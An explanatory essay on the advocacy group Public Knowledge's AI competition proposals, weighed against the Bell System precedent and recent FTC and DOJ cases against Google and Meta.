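Developers first train a foundation model on an enormous amount of text and other data, a stage called pre-training. An open-weight model lets a start-up skip this stage because someone else has already paid for it. Garcia and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would give potential competitors a head start and free them from needing a special relationship with a cloud provider.

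They also wanted developers to release training code, documentation and at least detailed information about the data along with the weights. They compared publishing weights alone to giving away a finished program without its source code, because others can use the model but cannot fully check or reproduce it. A year later, Garcia suggested tax breaks and grants for companies that open up part of their technology.

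Their historical example is a 1956 settlement between the government and the Bell System. It ended a seven-year antitrust case and made Bell license all its patents to competitors free of charge. According to Garcia and colleagues, the settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents, and the companies that built on the technology were mostly small and young.

A footnote in the filing gives the comparison's most important limit. Compulsory licensing does not work well where a dominant company has other ways to exclude its rivals. Bell gave up its patents but kept its telephone network. Similarly, a start-up with a free model still needs chips to run it and a way to reach customers, and the largest companies may control both.

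The settlement also barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications, so companies in other industries could use its patents without competing against it. Open weights come with no such restriction, so a cloud provider can release a free model, rent out the machines that run it, and sell a better model alongside. The court order was also binding, whereas most developers choose whether to release their weights and can stop when it no longer suits them.

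Anyone can also use an open-weight model for harm, and can remove its safeguards first. Garcia and colleagues replied that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools. Someone who wants to spread disinformation, for example, could already use Photoshop. In 2024 the federal telecommunications agency similarly found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised continued monitoring of the risks. Public Knowledge welcomed both the finding and the advice.

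Marginal risk is a sensible test, but its result changes as models improve. A model that can find security flaws in software poses a different problem from one that writes misleading posts, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The 2024 finding was about much weaker models, so it does not settle whether companies should release the weights of today's most capable models.

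### Public AI

Public Knowledge also wants the government to provide some of what start-ups now have to buy from large companies. Garcia (2025), in *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, called this "Public AI" and divided it into computing power, data and models. Federal agencies, universities and national laboratories would run computing centres. The Library of Congress could help prepare datasets, and government scientists would build models that anyone could use.

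Garcia started from the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. He wanted pilot schemes to extend similar access to entrepreneurs, small businesses and individuals. He also argued that government agencies would depend less on private suppliers if they could build their own models.

Garcia compared Public AI to the interstate highways, which helped businesses of all sizes without picking winners. A highway can carry most of the people who want to use it, but a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. If demand exceeded supply, officials would have to pick winners by choosing which start-ups got access. Chips also become outdated much faster than roads, so the government would have to keep replacing them.

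The bigger problem is how much the government would have to spend to compete with companies that were investing billions, and Garcia did not say how much it should spend. A modest programme could help universities and small developers adapt existing models or test new ideas, but it could not give them the means to train a model that competes with the best.

### Copyright and training data

Public Knowledge opposes any expansion of copyright that would make developers pay to train on published work. Garcia argued that existing law already allows such training, a reading that many rights holders dispute. He warned that expensive licences would drive small businesses and non-profits out of AI research. Large media companies would gain because they own the biggest collections of material to license, and that advantage would encourage them to merge.

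The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that joined Public Knowledge in endorsing AICOA, takes the opposite view of copyright. Supporters of this view argue that if training is free, the largest AI companies can use the work of publishers and artists to build products that compete with them. Licence fees, they argue, would correct this imbalance of power.

Both sides worry about large companies, but they want to protect different people from them. Garcia is right that a high fixed fee would be easier for Google to pay than for a start-up, but that is an argument only against high fixed fees. A fee that rose with a developer's revenue would burden small companies much less, and he does not consider one in his filing.

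Public Knowledge also agrees on this issue with its technology donors, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group opposed expanding copyright long before generative AI existed, so its position is hardly evidence that the donors bought its support. But free training on copyrighted work helps those companies as well as their smaller competitors, so it is a poor way to reduce the gap between them.

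### A digital regulator

Lewis wants Congress to create an agency to oversee digital platforms. It would have powers over competition, privacy and consumer protection, and could require platforms to be open about how they moderate content. In his statement on AI, he also proposed giving it authority over AI systems and automated decisions. The agency could support audits, help researchers get data, and protect some developers from lawsuits where appropriate.

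Lewis's main reason for favoring an agency is expertise. As he pointed out, Congress can correct a mistake in a law only by passing another one. An agency could change a rule as technology changed, and Congress would only have to supervise the agency.

Lewis said the regulator should work alongside antitrust enforcers, not replace them. A court can break up a company or punish past conduct, but it is badly placed to supervise an industry for years. His main example, the breakup of the Bell System, shows why both may be necessary. Long-distance carriers still had to connect to AT&T's former local companies to reach customers, and the FCC set the charges for interstate connections. Without such rules, the local companies could have used their control of the lines to limit competition.

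AICOA would create no new agency and would leave enforcement to lawsuits by the DOJ, the FTC and state attorneys general. In their fact sheet, the bill's sponsors present this as an advantage: "Courts will control remedies, not political officials or career bureaucrats." Public Knowledge has therefore endorsed a bill whose sponsors reject the kind of regulator that Lewis considers essential. It may be the best bill available, but it would leave judges to work out technical details that he thinks they need help with.

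### A start-up that rents from its rival

Suppose a start-up sells an AI tool for reviewing contracts. It rents computing power from a cloud provider that sells its own model and a similar contract tool.

An open-weight model would help at the beginning. The start-up could adapt it to legal work without paying for pre-training, and no model supplier could cut off its access. Public datasets might also help, and so might Public Knowledge's position on copyright if the start-up wanted to train on legal textbooks. A privacy law would make little difference, unless it made useful data harder to buy.

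Then the provider receives a shipment of new chips and gives its own team first use of them. The start-up has to wait, and its tool is now slower than the provider's. Owning a copy of the model doesn't help, because the start-up needs chips to run it. AICOA probably does not apply, since the provider's cloud has too few individual users. An antitrust case would require proof of monopoly power, or something close to it, and the start-up might run out of money before the case ended.

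A nondiscrimination rule for cloud computing would help the start-up by applying Lewis's principle of open access where the problem occurs. Congress would have to write the rule or authorise a digital regulator to do so. In the meantime, a public computing centre might let the start-up continue its research, but it probably could not serve thousands of paying customers.

AICOA becomes useful if the provider also owns a widely used office program and gives its own contract tool the best position in it. If the program counted as a covered platform, the provider would have to apply neutral standards to both tools. The bill gives private companies no right to sue, so the start-up would have to persuade the DOJ, the FTC or a state attorney general to bring the case.

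The provider could also raise its cloud prices for everyone, including its own model team. This would satisfy a simple nondiscrimination rule, because all customers would pay the same. But the money the provider's team pays would stay inside the company, while the start-up would lose its profit margin. Interoperability rules would make it cheaper for the start-up to move to another cloud, but moving would help only if a competitor had spare capacity at a better price. Otherwise a regulator would have to examine the provider's costs and limit what it charged, as regulators once did for telephone calls. Lewis did not ask for that power in his testimony or in his statement on AI.

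## What do they want from the FTC and the Justice Department?

New laws could take years to pass, but the FTC and the DOJ can already sue. In his March 2023 testimony, Lewis called the DOJ's case against Google and the FTC's case against Facebook "well-grounded in facts and law". He noted that enforcers appointed by Trump and by Biden had supported the cases, as had state attorneys general from both parties. He did not think the lawsuits would be enough, but he thought they mattered all the more because Congress had not passed the laws he wanted.

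Lewis wanted Congress to strengthen the FTC and the Justice Department. Congress had recently changed the fees that companies pay when they notify the government of a merger, and he wanted the extra money to go to the two agencies. He also endorsed Senator Klobuchar's Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act, which would let the government block a merger, or stop a dominant company from excluding rivals, by proving a lower risk of harm than courts now require.

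On AI, Lewis mainly asked the agencies to use the powers they already had. In April 2023 the FTC, the DOJ and two other agencies had pledged to enforce existing laws on competition, consumer protection and civil rights when companies used AI, though they did not commit to any particular case. Lewis supported the pledge in his November 2023 statement to the Senate's AI forum, and added that regulators would need enough money, staff and expertise to carry it out.

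### AI partnerships, chips and cloud computing

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Elise Phillips, policy counsel at Public Knowledge, welcomed the study and hoped it would lead to "strong regulatory oversight of AI markets".

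The group went a little further that September, when Public Knowledge and the Responsible Online Commerce Coalition (2024) answered an FTC and DOJ request for comments on serial acquisitions, which are strings of purchases that can make a company dominant even if each deal is small. According to Public Knowledge's *AI and Competition Comments*, the filing raised concerns about large technology companies buying AI start-ups and partnering with them.

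In a December letter to Senators Klobuchar and Mike Lee, Public Knowledge (2024) warned that cloud providers' prices and decisions about access could influence which AI companies succeeded. It was also worried about consolidation among chip makers, and cited a news report about a DOJ investigation of Nvidia. But it made only a general request on AI, that policymakers consider how to apply or adapt existing antitrust law.

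The FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025, reporting that three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers had involved more than $20 billion of investment. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, pointed to access to resources and the sharing of information as possible sources of future competition problems. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, thought the FTC report improved public understanding of the industry but dissented from one of its sections. Public Knowledge had looked forward to the results but does not appear to have responded to them publicly.

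Public Knowledge has named several concerns about AI, but it does not appear to have asked either agency to sue a particular AI company or undo a particular partnership. In its March 2025 filing on AI policy, it asked for public investment and more openness, not antitrust cases. The group therefore gives the agencies little guidance on the hardest question about partnerships, which is how to tell a deal that helps a start-up enter the market from one that ties it to a future rival.

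### The lesson from Microsoft

Public Knowledge has been much more specific about what should happen after the government wins a case. In its December 2024 letter, it argued that courts need both behavioural remedies, which limit what a company may do, and structural ones, which change what it owns.

Public Knowledge used the government's 2001 settlement with Microsoft as an example. A trial judge had ordered the company broken up, but an appeals court overturned the order. The settlement required Microsoft to share technical information and restricted its contracts. Public Knowledge gave these rules some credit for helping competition between browsers, but noted criticism that they needed years of supervision and were less forceful than a structural remedy. It concluded that future remedies should go further and might include forced sales of parts of a company.

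The same letter praised the agencies' new merger guidelines for addressing threats to "nascent competitors", young companies that might later challenge a dominant one. It also opposed proposals from Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy to cut staff at the agencies. An agency without enough investigators will struggle to review complicated deals between AI start-ups and cloud companies.

### Google search

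After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the search case in August 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist, Public Knowledge published the remedies it wanted. Its *Remedies Framework in U.S. v. Google LLC (2020)* (2025) would require Google to sell the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. It would also bar Google from making deals for preferential treatment as the default search engine, and require it to give qualified competitors access to its search index and data on how people use its results. An independent committee of five would check that Google complied.

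The list included nothing specific to AI. The DOJ paid more attention to the subject, and according to the consultancy FGS Global, competition in AI was an overriding theme of the government's argument about remedies.

In September 2025, Mehta gave the government part of what it wanted. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement, but he barred exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data. Over Google's objection, he extended the remedy to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. FGS Global quotes his warning that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI that it had used for search. This directly addressed Lewis's fear that dominance would carry over from one market to the next.

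But AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that AI developers were constantly "jockeying for a lead in quality" and that Google's models had no distinct advantage. He listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several others as competitors, and said they had plenty of capital. His other reason for not breaking up Google was that he thought the government had asked for too much, since Google had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints.

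Google and its critics disagreed about what the ruling meant for AI. Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, presented it as recognition that AI gives people many more ways to find information (*Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*, 2025). Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it left Google free to "carry over its search monopoly into AI".

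Phillips of Public Knowledge called the ruling a "kneecapped version of the government's proposal" but was pleased that it included data sharing. She concluded that courts "cannot be the end-all, be-all of antitrust" and repeated the call for new legislation. Her statement did not mention AI, but the group made that connection in 2026.

The DOJ and Google have both appealed in the search case. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

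### Google's advertising technology

The second Google case was about the systems that sell advertising space on other companies' websites. Publishers use one Google product to manage their ad space and another, an exchange called AdX, to auction it to advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The DOJ wanted Google to sell both.

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order a breakup. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that she thought a breakup would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and interoperability would do the same job. She also criticised the government for not having a buyer ready. Google must now let competing exchanges work with its publisher product on the same terms as AdX, and a monitor and a technical committee will check that it does. The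 order lasts six years, while the government had asked for 15.

Brinkema also cited AI as a reason for caution. She wrote that it could "threaten the stability and growth" of the kind of advertising at issue, although she accepted that AI had made less difference there than in search. Montoya objects that Google repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another when customers complained. The DOJ made a similar argument in court, warning that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

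That was also Public Knowledge's worry about the Microsoft settlement, because a rule against favouring your own product depends on how well people check the software. The same problem would affect the nondiscrimination rules that Lewis wants Congress to pass, which is a good argument for the digital regulator he proposes.

The DOJ praised the order but left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

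### The loss against Meta

The FTC did worse against Meta, formerly Facebook. It sued in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial, in November 2025, because he found that Meta was not currently a monopoly. By then it was competing with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive its antitrust case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The agency says Meta monopolised "personal social networking services", which people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. Meta replies that its users no longer do much of this. According to Meta's figures, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and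 5 per cent of Instagram's.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the three cases as failed government attempts to break up a large technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Are lawsuits too slow, or do markets correct themselves?

For Public Knowledge, the Meta case shows that the government can spend years and millions of dollars on a lawsuit and gain nothing. The group argues that by the time a case ends, the market has shifted and competitors may have disappeared. Its critics see that shift as a sign of competition. The libertarian Reason Foundation argues in *Proposed antitrust remedies for Google ignore the impact of AI* that new technology is a major source of competition which antitrust authorities often ignore. It notes that while the case against Google was still going on, chatbots took over many of the questions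 people used to ask search engines.

The Meta case is the critics' best evidence, because TikTok became a serious competitor without help from a court. Still, the FTC sued eight years after Facebook bought Instagram, and nobody knows how much more competition there would have been if Instagram had stayed independent.

Google's search business fits their theory less well. When Mehta decided on the remedy, Google was still dominant, no existing rival had taken market share from it and no new search engine had entered the market. He wrote that AI had improved search but had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics", as quoted in another Tech Policy Press article. If the market corrected itself, it should have changed more in the five years after the government sued. Chatbots may still weaken Google's dominance, but Google now owns one of the leading ones.

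ABC News reports that Alphabet's shares rose 45 per cent in the year after the ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. That suggests investors did not expect the remedy to hurt Google much, although some of the rise probably reflects its success in AI.

Lewis's claim about speed holds up better. The search case is now more than six years old, and the appeals court could still change the result. But slowness does not fully explain why Google was not broken up. Both judges could have ordered a breakup and decided against it, so a faster trial might have produced a similar remedy. The delay also gave them another reason for caution, because the chatbots they cited as possible competition barely existed when the DOJ first sued.

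### The Trump administration

The older cases continued after the change of president in January 2025. When the search remedy came out, the Justice Department presented it as the second Trump administration's victory in a case the first had begun. This supports Lewis's view that action against the largest platforms has backing in both parties.

AI policy changed more. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. It also told officials to review the agency's past orders and settlements and seek changes where appropriate.

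Garcia responded for Public Knowledge in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*. He called deregulation by itself "a handout to already-entrenched, powerful tech companies" and said the plan did too little about access to data, computing power and researchers. He did not mention the FTC review. He praised parts of the plan, including its support for open-weight models and for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

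"Handout" is too simple a description, since cutting rules can also help start-ups, which have fewer lawyers to help them comply. Garcia's argument is stronger for competition law, because start-ups gain little when the government stops policing much larger companies.

### Where Public Knowledge resists the FTC

A year later, Public Knowledge was trying to stop a different use of the FTC's power over AI. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Under the proposal, a developer could be deceiving consumers if it steered its model towards an ideological goal without prominently disclosing it. The FTC also suggested that federal law could override state AI laws that required such steering.

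Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Fight for the Future and EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) both campaign for civil liberties online. The three groups argued that developers make choices about values at every stage of building a model, so there is no neutral version for the FTC to restore. In their view, the government would be deciding which answers were true, which would violate the First Amendment.

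They also argued that the FTC lacked the legal authority. Public Knowledge had learned from its own defeat that an agency needs such authority. In 2008 it helped persuade the FCC to act against Comcast, a broadband provider, for interfering with file-sharing applications. A federal appeals court threw out the order two years later because the FCC had relied on a policy statement rather than a duty Congress had given it.

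The groups supported the FTC's cases against companies that made false claims about their AI products, such as one that advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. They also wrote that concentration in AI was "a genuine concern and a reason for competition enforcement". Public Knowledge's position is that the agency may police a company's market power and advertising, but not the opinions in its chatbot's answers.

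The comment raises a difficulty for Lewis's plan for a digital regulator. The groups accused the administration of treating Anthropic harshly for political reasons while ignoring similar or worse problems at Elon Musk's xAI. A new agency under the same president could face the same political pressure. A threat to restrict a company's access to computing power or customers might be just as effective as a threat over its chatbot's answers.

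### Antitrust relief for AI safety

In 2026 AI companies asked for relief from antitrust law so they could coordinate on safety. Under the Sherman Act, a promise by several developers to delay a dangerous model could look like an illegal agreement to hold back products. The FTC's chair expressed doubts about the request. Relief could make it easier for companies to agree on safety tests, but a broad exemption might also protect deals that kept prices high or slowed smaller rivals. Public Knowledge does not appear to have taken a public position on the request.
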